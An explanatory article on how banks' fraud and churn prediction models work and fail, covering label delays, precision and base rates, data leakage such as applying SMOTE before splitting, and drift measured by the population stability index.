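# Fraud and Churn Prediction in Banking: How the Models Fail and What Is Required of Them

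## What fraud and churn models predict, and what banks do with the scores

Retail banks have long used statistical models to detect fraud and predict churn. A fraud model scores a payment, an application or an account on how likely it is to be fraudulent. A churn model scores a customer on how likely they are to close their account or move most of their business elsewhere, which bankers also call attrition. Each model takes in a row of facts and outputs a number, the score. Some banks read the score as a probability, so that 0.03 means three chances in a hundred, and others use it only to rank cases. Either way, the score has no effect until the bank sets a threshold above which it will act and decides what action to take.

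Fraud takes two forms, which leave different traces. In unauthorised fraud, a criminal pays with stolen card details or a hijacked login, without the customer's involvement. In authorised fraud, the customer is deceived into sending the money personally, for example by a caller posing as the bank or by an offer of an investment that does not exist. PYMNTS's *Authorized Fraud Puts Bank Intervention to the Test* (2026) points out that many of the usual checks work as intended in an authorised scam. The customer has the right credentials, may even come to the branch, and confirms the payment when asked. The article's example is a lawsuit over a $390,000 scam, which accuses employees of the US bank PNC of missing warning signs in two transactions on consecutive days. Because the customer's identity is not in doubt, a model has little evidence to use except how far the payment departs from what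 this customer normally does.

### One card payment

Suppose a customer enters a card number on an online shop's page to buy a phone for €600. The shop's bank sends a request through a card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, to the bank that issued the card. The request includes the amount, the currency, the time, the shop's country and line of business, and how the customer entered the card details.

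The issuing bank has perhaps a second or two to answer. Its systems check that the card is valid and that the account can cover the purchase. They also use the customer's history to calculate the fraud model's inputs, such as how many payments the card has made in the past hour, how €600 compares with the customer's usual purchase, and whether the card has paid this shop before. The model turns these inputs into a score.

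If the score is low, the bank approves the payment and the customer notices nothing. If it is middling, the bank may ask the customer to confirm the payment, typically with a one-time code or a tap in the banking app. For online purchases, this step often comes just before the payment request and uses a separate score. If the score is high, the bank declines the payment. Holding a payment is mostly practical for transfers between accounts, because a shop needs an answer at once, but a transfer can wait while an analyst calls the customer.

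The more severe actions affect the whole account. A freeze stops money from leaving while the bank investigates. If the bank concludes that the customer is taking part in the fraud, for instance by passing on stolen money, it may close the account permanently. A frozen current account can leave an honest customer unable to pay rent, which is far worse than the annoyance of a declined phone purchase. A bank therefore needs a separate threshold for each action, and should set each one by weighing the harm from a missed fraud against the harm from a false alarm, in which the bank flags a legitimate case.

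### One customer's churn score

Churn scoring runs at a slower pace. At the end of each month, the bank compiles a record for each customer, with the balance and its recent direction, the number of card payments, whether a salary still arrives, the products held and any complaints. The model estimates each customer's chance of leaving within a fixed period, for example three months. Defining leaving is harder than it looks. The bank selects as many of the highest-scoring customers as its budget allows, removes those it may not contact, and passes the rest to a call centre or an email campaign. Those contacted might be offered a better savings rate or a waived fee. At the end of the period, the bank checks which customers have stayed.

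A false alarm about churn is comparatively cheap, because the bank loses only a discount it did not need to give. But churn predictions have a complication that fraud predictions mostly lack, which is that the bank uses them to try to change the outcome they predict. Whether a payment is fraudulent is already settled when the request arrives, while a customer who is likely to leave may still be persuaded to stay. If a customer with a high churn score receives an offer and stays, the prediction may have been wrong or the offer may have worked, and that customer's record alone cannot show which.

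### Where the labels come from

A model learns from past cases whose outcomes the bank has recorded. These outcomes, called labels, are "fraud" or "not fraud" for a fraud model and "left" or "stayed" for a churn model. Banks seldom see fraud happen, so a fraud label nearly always comes from a later report or judgement.

The main source of fraud labels for card payments is the chargeback, in which a cardholder disputes a payment and the issuing bank claims the money back from the shop's bank. Many disputes arrive within days or weeks, when customers check the app or their monthly statement, but the card networks' rules generally allow around 120 days. A bank that wants nearly complete labels for January therefore has to wait until the end of May. For transfers, the bank depends on customers' reports. A customer who finds that a thief has emptied their account may call the same day, but the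 victim of an investment scam may keep believing in the investment for months, and some victims never report the loss.

Analysts supply the quickest labels, often within hours or days of an alert. But they mostly review cases that a rule or model has already flagged, so the bank learns little from them about payments that raised no alert. Hardly anyone confirms that an ordinary payment was legitimate, and the bank assumes it was once enough time has passed without a complaint. Errors occur in both directions, because some customers overlook small thefts and others dispute purchases they really made.

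Churn is easy to label when a customer closes an account, because the bank knows the closing date immediately. But many customers move their salary to another bank and leave a small balance behind, so the old bank has to decide how long an account must be idle before it counts as lost. That waiting period delays the label. If the model predicts departures over the next three months, the labels for customers scored at the end of January are complete only at the end of April, so the newest usable training data are always at least three months old.

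### Rules, trees and networks

The oldest method of scoring is the fixed rule, a condition that an analyst writes by hand, such as declining a payment if the same card is used in person in two distant countries within an hour. Staff can read a rule, explain it to a customer and add a new one in an afternoon. But a rule treats every customer alike, and criminals who discover a €500 limit will take slightly less.

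A tree ensemble learns its conditions from labelled data. A single decision tree sorts cases by yes-or-no questions (is the amount above €300? is the shop new to this card?) and gives each final group a score. One tree is unstable, so an ensemble combines hundreds. A random forest builds them separately on resampled data and averages their results. Gradient boosting builds them one after another, with each tree correcting the errors of the earlier ones.

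A neural network passes the inputs through layers of weighted sums, with a simple non-linear step after each layer, and training gradually adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the labels. Networks have transformed work on images and text, but their advantage on tables of customer data is much less clear. Roy, Singh and Shaw (2026), in *Customer Churn Prediction on Structured Data Using FT-Transformer and Stacking Ensembles*, cite a comparison on 45 tabular datasets in which tree methods performed consistently well. One reason is that the quantity to predict often jumps at a particular value of an input. A tree can capture that jump with one threshold, whereas a network tends to fit smooth curves. Trees also ignore useless columns more readily.

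Practice in finance seems to match. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a Bank of England survey of British financial firms, found that gradient boosting accounted for 32% of all reported uses of AI, and transformers, the type of network behind language models, for 10%. Those shares cover every use of AI, not just fraud and churn. Banks also still use rules, and can easily run a few dozen alongside a learned model.

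### Precision, recall and the base rate

If 1,000 of 1,000,000 payments are fraudulent, and a model flags 80% of those and 0.5% of the legitimate payments, the counts are as follows.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Legitimate | 4,995 | 994,005 | 999,000 |
| Total | 5,795 | 994,205 | 1,000,000 |

Recall is the share of all fraud that the model flags, here 800 out of 1,000, or 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of legitimate payments that it flags, 4,995 out of 999,000, or 0.5%. Precision is the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent, 800 out of 5,795, or about 14%. So even with 80% recall and a 0.5% false-alarm rate, the model produces roughly six false alarms for every fraud it catches. An analyst who can clear 50 alerts a day would need about 116 days to review them all.

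The cause is the base rate, the share of fraud among all payments. Write p for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false-alarm rate. Then

precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p)).

When p is one in a thousand, there are 999 legitimate payments for every fraudulent one, so even a tiny f makes the false alarms, f(1 − p), outnumber the frauds caught. If fraud made up 1% of payments, the same model's precision would rise to about 62%. To reach 50% precision at the original base rate, with recall still at 80%, the bank would have to cut the false-alarm rate to 0.08%. A precision figure is therefore of little use to a bank whose fraud rate differs from the one in the test.

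Accuracy, the share of all cases that the model classifies correctly, is useless for this purpose. The model above classifies 994,805 of a million payments correctly, an accuracy of 99.5%. A model that approves every payment catches no fraud, yet it has a higher accuracy of 99.9% because about 999,000 of the payments are legitimate. *Data Leakage and Deceptive Performance* (Hayat and Magnier, 2025) reviews a long series of papers on card fraud, including one whose network had an accuracy of 97.2% but a recall of 39%.

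Researchers often prefer to summarise a model's performance over all possible thresholds, usually with the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate, and the area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen fraud receives a higher score than a randomly chosen legitimate payment, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. Hayat and Magnier warn that this curve can make a model look better than it is when fraud is rare. In the example, a false-alarm rate of 0.5% is almost at the ideal edge of the plot, although it means thousands of wrongly flagged customers. Hayat and Magnier recommend plotting precision against recall instead. They also treat recall as more important than precision, arguing that a missed fraud costs much more than a false alarm. That may well be true of individual cases, but with six false alarms for each fraud caught, either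 kind of error could cost more in total.

### The public datasets

Banks rarely publish customer data, so much academic research relies on a handful of public files. The standard file for fraud contains 284,807 card payments that European cardholders made over two days in September 2013. Of these, 492 (0.17%) are fraudulent. Each payment has 30 columns: the amount, the time, and 28 numbers that the publishers derived from the original fields by principal component analysis, which replaces a set of variables with weighted combinations of them. They did this to protect privacy, and also withheld the names and meanings of the original fields.

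The file is genuine and its imbalance is realistic, but it has severe limits. No column identifies the card, so a researcher cannot compute how many payments a card made in the past hour or how a purchase compares with its owner's habits. Issuing banks rely on these quantities. Two days of data cannot show whether a model still works a month later. A researcher who sets aside a fifth of the file for testing has only about 98 frauds, so each one that the model catches or misses changes recall by about a percentage point. Differences of a point or less between methods are therefore close to noise. Hayat and Magnier add that large networks may be excessive for data already compressed in this way. Many published tests on the file have a more basic fault, because information from the test cases leaked into the training.

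The standard dataset in churn research is a table of 10,000 bank customers, about 20% of whom left. Each row describes one customer, with columns such as age, country, balance and number of products, and a label showing whether the customer left. Churn is much more common than card fraud, so the base-rate problem is milder, but accuracy is still misleading. Roy and colleagues note that a model that predicts "no churn" for everybody is 80% accurate. Their best model, which combines a neural network with gradient-boosted trees, reached an AUC of 0.861 on this dataset. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 62.1%, which was 3.4 points higher than a plain neural network's and a statistically significant gain over repeated tests. Precision and recall cannot both exceed the F1 score, so either the model misses more than a third of the customers who leave, or more than a third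 of the customers it flags would have stayed.

The more serious weakness is that the table is static. It gives one balance per customer and no history, although a balance that has halved since spring is probably a better warning than one that has always been low. Because the table has no dates, nobody can check whether the columns describe customers before or after they decided to leave. The missing dates also make it impossible to reproduce the monthly cycle of a working churn model, in which the bank scores customers and then waits for the outcome. The table is adequate for comparing one algorithm with another, but it gives very little idea of how well either would do inside a bank.

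### How many banks use such models

The newest official figures for Britain come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), the fourth survey of its kind. The Bank published it on 26 October 2026 with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of financial firms. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded and 86% of them were using AI, compared with 75% in 2024. The regulators cautioned that the two groups of respondents differ, which limits direct comparison.

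The Bank of England reported that 33% of the 118 respondents to the 2024 survey were using AI for fraud detection, and a further 31% expected to do so within three years. Only 50 of the respondents were UK banks. The others included insurers and asset managers, many of which have few customer payments to screen, so the share among retail banks was probably higher.

Surveys elsewhere give larger figures. *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Garvey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a worldwide study led from Cambridge with the International Monetary Fund and other bodies, found that 58% of industry respondents used AI for fraud detection, though this appears to include firms still at the pilot stage. In the United States, a 2025 PYMNTS survey found that 61% of institutions used machine learning or AI against fraud, and that 70% used behavioural analytics, which compares a payment with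 the customer's past behaviour. The surveys put different questions to different kinds of firm, so the figures should not be read as growth from a third to nearly two thirds.

Figures for retention are much harder to find. The European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU regulator, observed in *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (2025) that 92% of EU banks were deploying AI. It lists fraud detection and the profiling of customers by behaviour among the uses, but gives no percentage for either. In its *Risk Assessment Questionnaire (RAQ)* (2026), the EBA asks banks which AI techniques they apply to each of 19 uses. Real-time fraud detection and real-time payment monitoring are listed separately, but churn prediction is not listed. A bank would presumably report a churn model under "other profiling", together with every other way of sorting customers into groups, so even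 the complete answers could not show how many European banks try to predict who will leave.

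## Leakage: test results that use information the bank will not have

Before a bank relies on a model, it trains the model on some past cases and tests it on others to estimate how well it will perform in use. Leakage makes that estimate unreliable. It occurs when training or testing uses information that the bank will not have when it uses the model. Leakage usually makes the test result look better than it should, and the bank may find out only when the model performs worse on live cases.

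*Leakage in data mining* (Kaufman, Rosset and colleagues, 2012) gives the standard definition of leakage as the introduction of information about the outcome that "should not be legitimately available to mine from". A column in the bank's database is illegitimate in this sense if it was still empty when the bank had to decide. For the €600 phone purchase in the previous section, the legitimate information is whatever the bank held in the second before it answered the shop.

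Most of the evidence on how common leakage is comes from outside banking. Kapoor and Narayanan's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) collected reviews from 17 research fields and counted 329 papers with errors. Their 2023 paper, *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, lowered the count to 294. Princeton University's running list, also titled *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown by May 2024 to 648 papers in 30 fields, none of which is banking. In AI as Normal Technology's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that the true number is far higher, because reviewers who look for leakage systematically often find it in most of the papers they sample.

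Kapoor and Narayanan also reanalysed research on predicting civil wars. Several papers had claimed that complex models beat logistic regression, a decades-old method that turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the leakage, the advantage disappeared in every case. They needed the papers' data and code to find each of these errors.

### How the information gets in

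The most obvious source of leakage is a feature recorded after the outcome. IBM's *What is data leakage in machine learning?* gives the example of a card-fraud table with a column for whether the payment led to a chargeback. That column almost repeats the label, and it is blank for every payment the bank has yet to approve. Subtler cases arise because many databases overwrite an account's history with its current state. If the fraud team blocks a card after a theft, a table extracted a month later may show "blocked" beside the payment that led to the block.

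Leakage can also come from preprocessing the data before splitting it into training and test cases. Researchers commonly rescale each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its spread. If they compute the mean over the whole file, the test cases slightly influence the training data. This error seems to matter very little, although textbooks often lead with it. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, ran the same models with and without each kind of leakage on 2,047 public datasets. Rescaling and similar steps on the full data changed the AUC by no more than 0.005 in almost every condition. Trying several model configurations and keeping the one with the best test score raised the AUC by 0.040 on average, and choosing the best-scoring random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices) raised it by 0.045.

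Those two larger effects depend on dataset size. The typical dataset in Roth's collection has about 1,900 rows, and the seed effect had vanished by 5,000 rows. Banks have far more rows, but the standard card-fraud file has so few frauds to test on that a researcher who tries enough variants can probably still find one that scores well by luck.

Information also leaks when the same customer appears in both the training and test data. Suppose a thief makes six payments with a stolen card in one afternoon. A random split by payment might put five in the training set and one in the test set. The model can flag the test payment because it resembles the other five, but in service the bank has to stop the first payment. Keeping all of a customer's records in one set prevents this, but it is not always necessary. Kapoor and Narayanan make an exception when the claim concerns cases with the same dependence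 between training and test records, and a churn model that scores the same customers every month seems to fit. Testing that model on existing customers is fair if the training records are older than the test records, but the result is little evidence of how well it works for people who joined last week.

Grouping by customer does not prevent leakage from a feature computed from the labels. Korkmaz (2026) demonstrates this in *bioLeak*, a software package for finding leakage in medical research. The simulation had 40 patients with three measurements each, and each patient's measurements were kept together in either the training or the test data. A model with mostly random inputs scored an AUC of 0.54, close to guessing. When Korkmaz added each patient's average outcome as an input, the AUC rose to 0.92. A bank would make the same mistake if it used the share of a customer's payments that turned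 out to be fraudulent, calculated over the whole file, including the payment being tested.

Finally, a random split lets the model train on payments made after those it is tested on. Payments from June help it predict payments from March, though the bank could not have known in March which tricks criminals would adopt later. On Roth's 14 datasets with verified dates, random splitting raised the AUC by 0.023 on average. *ERP-RiskBench* (2026) found a larger effect in company purchasing data, where random splitting raised the Matthews correlation coefficient, a measure that runs from −1 to 1, by 0.08 to 0.12 compared with a split by time and group.

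### SMOTE

Because fraud is so rare, many researchers rebalance the data, most often with SMOTE, the synthetic minority over-sampling technique, which manufactures additional frauds by the rule

x_new = x_i + λ(x_j − x_i).

Here x_i is a real fraud, x_j is one of its nearest neighbours among the other frauds, and λ is a random number between 0 and 1. The new case lies on the straight line between the two real ones. If one fraud was for €400 on a card with two payments in the past hour, its neighbour was for €440 on a card with four, and λ is 0.25, the artificial fraud is for €410 on a card with 2.5 payments.

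SMOTE creates each artificial fraud by interpolating between two real ones. If a researcher splits the data first and applies SMOTE only to the training part, both real frauds come from the training data and nothing leaks. If the researcher applies SMOTE before the split, an artificial fraud in the training data may be based on a real fraud in the test set. If it lies nine-tenths of the way towards that real fraud, the training data contain a near-copy of a test case, with its label. When a fifth of the data goes to the test set, the chance that at least one of the two real frauds lands there is 1 − 0.8², or 36%.

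The contamination is extreme on the European card file. Balancing its 492 frauds against 284,315 legitimate payments requires 283,823 artificial frauds, about 577 for each real one. With SMOTE's usual five neighbours, roughly 115 artificial frauds lie on the line from each fraud to each neighbour. An 80/20 split then puts about 92 of these in the training set and 23 in the test set. Fewer than two in a thousand test frauds are real, and nearly all the others have training frauds close on either side.

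Applying SMOTE before splitting the data also balances the test set, so half of the test cases are frauds. This higher base rate is easy to confuse with the leak, but it would raise precision even if there were no near-copies.

### The published card-fraud results

Hayat and Magnier reviewed 20 published methods for the European card file. In about half, they found or suspected that the researchers had balanced the whole file before splitting it. In one of these papers, the researchers had also rescaled the data before the split, and they reported a recall of 100%. Hayat and Magnier also say that most of the work ignores the order in which payments were made. Several of their verdicts are inferences from unclear descriptions. They call some of this vagueness intentional, but unclear descriptions do not show that anyone meant to hide an error.

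They then made the mistake on purpose, applying SMOTE to the whole file before splitting it, and trained a very small neural network. With no hidden layer, which makes the network little more than a logistic regression, it had a recall of 93.9% and a precision of 97.6%. With one hidden layer of 16 neurons, recall reached 99.9% and precision 99.2%, better than many of the elaborate published systems.

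The experiment shows that a near-perfect score on this file is not evidence of a good model. It does not show how much of the score came from the leak, because Hayat and Magnier did not run the same network with the steps in the right order. Popova and Gardi (2025) provide a partial comparison in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, where they report applying SMOTE only to the training data. On a test set that was half fraud, their logistic regression had a precision of 97.4% and a recall of 88.3%. On the original mix of payments, its recall was almost the same, at 88.6%, but its precision was 6.1%. The precision formula in the previous section predicts that fall almost exactly from the change in base rate.

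So the simplest flawed network's 97.6% precision came largely from the balanced test set, which would have produced a similar figure without any leak. The leak probably raised recall more than precision, especially in the larger networks. Roth found that rows duplicated across the training and test sets raise the test scores of flexible models, such as decision trees, much more than those of simple ones, because flexible models can memorise individual cases.

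Less flattering tests on the same file give a better idea of what is achievable. Without any rebalancing, Popova and Gardi's random forest caught 78.9% of frauds with a precision of 94.2%. Kabane (2024), in *Impact of Sampling Techniques and Data Leakage on XGBoost Performance*, trained gradient-boosted trees and obtained an F1 score of 94.0% with no rebalancing and 92.6% with SMOTE after the split. Popova and Gardi's F1 for the same algorithm without rebalancing was only 84.3%, so the two papers may average the score differently. Even so, SMOTE did not improve the score in Kabane's comparison when it was applied only to the training data. *ERP-RiskBench* deliberately applied SMOTE before the split, which raised the area under the precision-recall curve on card-fraud data by more than 0.15. A researcher who does this by mistake may conclude that SMOTE helps far more than it does.

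### An audit of a churn benchmark

*The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (Roy, 2026; not the study by Roy, Singh and Shaw) is the most systematic measurement of this error. It audits a widely used churn table, which covers 7,043 customers of a fictional telecoms company, not a bank. Of these customers, 26.5% leave. One much-cited paper reports 99.01% accuracy on this table.

Roy trained 1,200 models, covering every combination of ten kinds of classifier, 15 random seeds, four orderings of the preparatory steps and two ways of handling the imbalance. The two ways were SMOTE and class weighting, which makes an error on a leaver count for more during training and creates no new cases. The averages for the right and wrong orders were as follows.

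| Order of steps | Handling of imbalance | Accuracy | F1 for leavers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split first | SMOTE | 76.8% | 57.9% |
| Split first | Class weighting | 76.6% | 57.0% |
| Split last | SMOTE | 84.0% | 83.9% |
| Split last | Class weighting | 76.7% | 57.2% |

Roy reports that preprocessing the data before splitting it inflates F1 by 13.1 points. That figure averages the SMOTE runs, where the inflation is about 26 points, with the class-weighted runs, where F1 barely changed. The inflation with SMOTE ranges from 15 points for logistic regression to 30 for a neural network. The small change with class weighting is unsurprising because rescaling is then the only step before the split. Those runs are still a useful control, and they support Roth's finding that rescaling is nearly harmless.

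Roy attributes the inflation to near-copies, and measured that 36.6% of the synthetic training points had at least one parent in the test set. An 80/20 split produces about 36% by chance, so the figure is not peculiar to telecoms customers. But near-copies cannot be the whole explanation, because SMOTE had also balanced the test set. Roy's averages allow a rough estimate of each effect. With the steps in the right order, the SMOTE models caught about 60% of leavers and wrongly flagged about 17% of the customers who stayed. At those rates, F1 would have been about 68% if half of the test customers had been leavers. So around 10 of the 26 points come from the changed base rate, and around 16 from the leak.

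Roy repeated the comparison on two other tables. On the 10,000-customer bank churn table from the previous section, applying SMOTE before the split raised F1 by 30.5 points, while class weighting raised it by 0.02 points. On a table from an Iranian telecoms company, SMOTE before the split raised F1 by 12.7 points. Roy concludes that the effect grows with class imbalance, but the printed figures do not support this, because the Iranian table is more imbalanced than the bank's and shows a smaller effect.

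Leakage of this kind does not explain the accuracy of 99.01% either. Roy did not reproduce the paper that reported it and does not claim that its test had leakage. Even the leaky SMOTE models averaged only 84.0%, while a model that predicts "stays" for everybody would score 73.5%. The 99% paper used a variant of SMOTE that also deletes cases whose neighbours carry a different label. If this variant was applied to the whole table, it would have removed many of the hardest customers from the test, which might account for some of the difference.

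### Hard cases

It can be hard to tell whether a feature is legitimate. One popular table on Kaggle, a website that hosts datasets and competitions, is called BankChurners and covers about 10,000 credit card customers. Its last two columns contain the output of a classifier that somebody ran before publishing the data. These values separate leavers from stayers almost perfectly, so a model that includes them will appear to perform very well. The publisher advises users to delete both columns.

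A model's output can be a legitimate input to another model, depending on what information went into it and when the bank had that information. For example, a bank can feed last month's churn score into this month's model, since it has that score when it decides. The BankChurners columns are illegitimate because the earlier classifier almost certainly used the labels that the new model has to predict.

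A "closure request" field is harder to judge. C3 AI, a software company, mentions customers who have in effect closed their account before the transaction is complete. Suppose the bank scores its customers on 31 January and extracts its training table in May. If the field was filled in on 10 February, it leaks. If the customer made the request on 20 January, the bank already had the information, so by the strict definition nothing leaks. The test result is still misleading, because some of the model's correct predictions are of departures that customers had already announced. Kapoor and Narayanan discuss a similar case in medicine, a model that predicts high blood pressure from the use of blood-pressure drugs. The prediction is trivial if the doctor already knows about the drugs. The bank's best course is to exclude customers who have already asked to leave from both training and testing.

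A feature can make a model's explanation misleading even when it does not leak information. In Roy's telecoms table, the total a customer has paid is almost exactly the monthly charge multiplied by the number of months, with an R² of 0.999 (1 would be a perfect fit). Removing the total lowered accuracy by only 0.18 points, yet it ranked ninth in importance under SHAP, a method that divides each prediction among its inputs. The company knows the total at decision time, so this is not leakage and the measured accuracy is valid. But SHAP splits credit among columns that carry the same information, and a manager might read the ranking as evidence that total spending drives departures. Roy suggests checking how well the other columns predict each numeric column, and examining any with an R² above 0.95. The highest value in the bank churn table was 0.094, but a bank's internal tables probably would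 have columns above the threshold, because they contain many totals and running averages.

Kapoor and Narayanan define leakage broadly enough to include any test set that does not represent the population the claim is about, such as one artificially balanced to be half fraud. The narrower definition used here excludes balanced test sets, because neither training nor testing draws on anything the bank would lack. It is the more practical definition because it separates results that can be corrected by calculation from those that require a new test. Anyone who knows the recall, the false-alarm rate and the true base rate can calculate the real precision from a balanced test, as the figures from Popova and Gardi show. A leak makes the recall and the false-alarm rate themselves wrong, so the test has to be run again.

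### Splitting first, and splitting by time

Kaufman and colleagues recommend a "learn-predict separation", which keeps the data a model learns from apart from the cases it has to predict. The bank splits the data first, then fits every later step on the training part alone, including the means for rescaling, the values that replace missing entries, the choice of features and any SMOTE. It applies the fitted steps unchanged to the test cases, but never resamples those cases. If the bank uses cross-validation, which tests on each part of the data in turn, it has to refit every step in each round.

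A bank also needs to choose its model and threshold without using the test set. If it compares 20 models on the test set and reports the best result, it has in effect used the test set for training. The usual solution is to make these choices on a separate validation set and use the test set only once, for the final measurement.

An out-of-time test uses only cases from a later period than all the training data. This prevents training on the future and resembles the bank's real task. A model can score much lower on such a test than on validation data. *Leakage Safe Graph Features for Interpretable Fraud Detection in Temporal Transaction Networks* (2026) describes a random forest whose features used only past transactions. Its average precision, which summarises the precision-recall curve, was 0.925 on the validation data and 0.537 on a later period. The AUC fell less, from 0.977 to 0.853.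 Part of the fall in average precision reflects a lower rate of illicit transactions in the later period, and part reflects real changes in the transactions.

Splitting the data by time is not enough to prevent leakage, because labels arrive late. Suppose a bank wants to know how a model would perform if it went live on 1 June. Given the 120-day dispute period, the bank would by then have nearly complete labels only for payments up to the end of January. A realistic test trains the model on those payments and scores June's, leaving a gap from February to May. Training on payments up to 31 May with the labels as they stand in October would give the model four months of information that the bank would not have had on 1 June.

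When a model predicts churn over the next three months, a gap of at least three months between the training and test records keeps their label periods from overlapping. If the training records date from the end of January, their labels cover February to April, while test records from the end of February have labels for March to May. A customer who leaves on 10 March then counts as a leaver in both sets, with nearly identical records. A fair test needs records from the end of April or later.

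A long gap between the training and test periods discards recent data and makes the tested model older. The bank can instead record when it learned each label and train on every label it had by the training date. This keeps the frauds that customers report quickly, but it also treats recent payments without a complaint as legitimate when some are not. The bank therefore has to choose between losing recent data and accepting some wrong labels.

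### Rebuilding features as they stood

Each past case must also have the feature values that the bank would have computed at the time. For a payment at time t, a count of payments in the past hour must cover only the hour before t. But a bank typically calculates such features twice, once in bulk from stored history for training and once in live software for scoring, and small differences arise between the two.

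*KONTOGRAPH* (Abolfadl, 2026) describes automated tests for leakage. The system screens instant euro payments for money laundering and related crimes, including scams in which the victim authorises the transfer. Abolfadl specified each of 29 features once, and software translated each specification into code for both bulk and live use. One set of tests generates random streams of payments and checks that the two versions agree. Another replaces all events from time t onward with different ones and checks that feature values before t have not changed. Any change means that a value depended on future events, and the test detects this without assuming a cause.

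The tests exposed three defects that human code reviewers had missed. For an account's first payment, the count of earlier payments was one instead of zero. Requests for an account's outgoing history could return its incoming history. Events in the same millisecond as the payment being evaluated could enter a window that should have contained only earlier events.

Abolfadl states that all three defects would have inflated the reported performance, but gives no measurements with and without them. The claim is plausible for the last defect, which let in information from the wrong side of the boundary. The other two look more like ordinary errors that feed the model wrong values, and they might just as easily have lowered its score. All the data are simulated (about 1.56 million payments over 270 days), so the study cannot show how much such defects would matter at a bank. The finding that the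 tests caught faults reviewers had overlooked depends much less on how realistic the payments are.

Abolfadl first planned to leave a 30-day gap between periods, but shortened it to one day after finding that 30 days would remove 79% of the usable data. To compensate, the system uses a label only if the simulated investigator had reached a verdict by the cutoff date. Abolfadl also fixed the measures and the splits before building any model, which guards against choosing whichever test gives the best result.

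Automated tests of this kind rely on the recorded times. If staff enter a closure request on 10 February but date it 20 January, the software will treat it as something the bank knew on 20 January. A bank can catch such cases by running a new model on live payments without acting on its scores, because a live system can use only information the bank already has. Once the labels have matured, the bank can compare the live results with the earlier test. Worse live results may point to leakage, but they can also mean that customers or criminals have changed their behaviour since the training data ended.

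## Drift: models that go out of date

Drift is a change in the cases a model scores, or in how their outcomes depend on the inputs, after the period covered by the training data. The model keeps applying the patterns of that period to payments and customers that no longer follow them, so it can become inaccurate even if it passed a properly run test.

### Three kinds of change

Write x for the inputs that describe a case and y for its outcome, which is 1 for fraud or departure and 0 otherwise.

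Covariate drift is a change in P(x), the distribution of the inputs. For example, if a bank takes over a smaller one whose customers are mostly students, its fraud model will score many more small late-night payments, but a late-night payment of a given kind will be no more likely to be fraudulent than before.

A change in P(y), the outcome rate, is usually called prior probability shift. Suppose criminals steal a large batch of card numbers from a retailer, and fraud doubles from one payment in a thousand to two. If fraudulent and legitimate payments each look as they did before, the model in the first section keeps its recall of 80% and its false-alarm rate of 0.5%. Its precision rises from 14% to 24%, although the model is no better at distinguishing fraudulent payments from legitimate ones.

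Concept drift is a change in P(y|x), the chance of the outcome given the inputs. It is usually the most harmful of the three, because something the model learned has become false. For example, payments that customers make from their own phones with the right passcode may be almost always legitimate for years. Once scammers start persuading customers to send such payments, the same inputs carry a higher chance of fraud. In churn prediction, customers with large idle balances who used to stay might begin to leave because a rival bank has raised its savings rate.

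The three quantities are linked by

P(y) = Σ P(y|x) P(x),

where the sum runs over all possible inputs. The outcome rate therefore cannot change unless the inputs or the relation also change. In the stolen-card example the relation does change, since every payment is now riskier, but it changes by the same factor in the odds for every payment. The ranking stays correct and only the probabilities are wrong.

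A bank cannot observe the three kinds of drift equally well. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) classifies a change in the inputs as visible before outcomes arrive, a change in the outcome rate as partly visible before then, and a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes as invisible until they arrive.

### Drift, leakage and chance

A model with leakage performs worse in use than in testing from the first day, whereas a drifting model starts near its test result and declines. To tell them apart, a bank can wait for complete labels and measure the model's performance month by month from the end of the training data, with every feature rebuilt as it stood at the time. Good results in the first month and bad ones in the sixth suggest drift. Retraining can also help identify leakage, because a leaky model retrained on fresh data will again test well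 and again fail in use. A sudden fall on the day of a software release often has a simpler cause, such as a field that has started to arrive empty.

The figures also vary by chance. If a bank confirms 100 frauds a month and the model's true recall is 80%, the measured recall will lie between about 72% and 88% in 19 months out of 20. With 1,000 frauds, the range narrows to roughly 77.5% to 82.5%. In practice, measured recall varies more than this, because one thief may make six similar payments that the model either catches or misses together. A five-point fall in one month is therefore weak evidence of drift at a small bank and fairly strong evidence at a large one.

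A model's precision can fall just because fraud has become rarer. A bank that tracks only precision might then rebuild a model that still works as well as before.

### The population stability index

Because labels arrive late, banks also compare the current scores or inputs with those in the training data. The most common measure is the population stability index,

PSI = Σ (a − e) · ln(a/e),

where e is the share of cases in a band at training, a is the current share, and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose the shares of customers with low, middle and high scores move from 50%, 30% and 20% to 35%, 30% and 35%.

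| Score band | e | a | a − e | ln(a/e) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.50 | 0.35 | −0.15 | −0.357 | 0.054 |
| Middle | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| High | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.560 | 0.084 |

The index is about 0.14. The difference and the logarithm always have the same sign, so no term is negative, and a fall in one band cannot cancel a rise in another.

By custom, banks take no action when the population stability index is below 0.10, investigate when it is between 0.10 and 0.25, and may rebuild the model when it is higher. The example therefore calls for an investigation. Potgieter, van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, trace both the index and its cut-offs to Lewis, who suggested the two numbers as part of an example in his 1994 work on credit scoring and gave no statistical argument for them. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties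 of Population Stability Index*, objects that banks apply the cut-offs without considering how often these raise a false alarm or miss a real shift.

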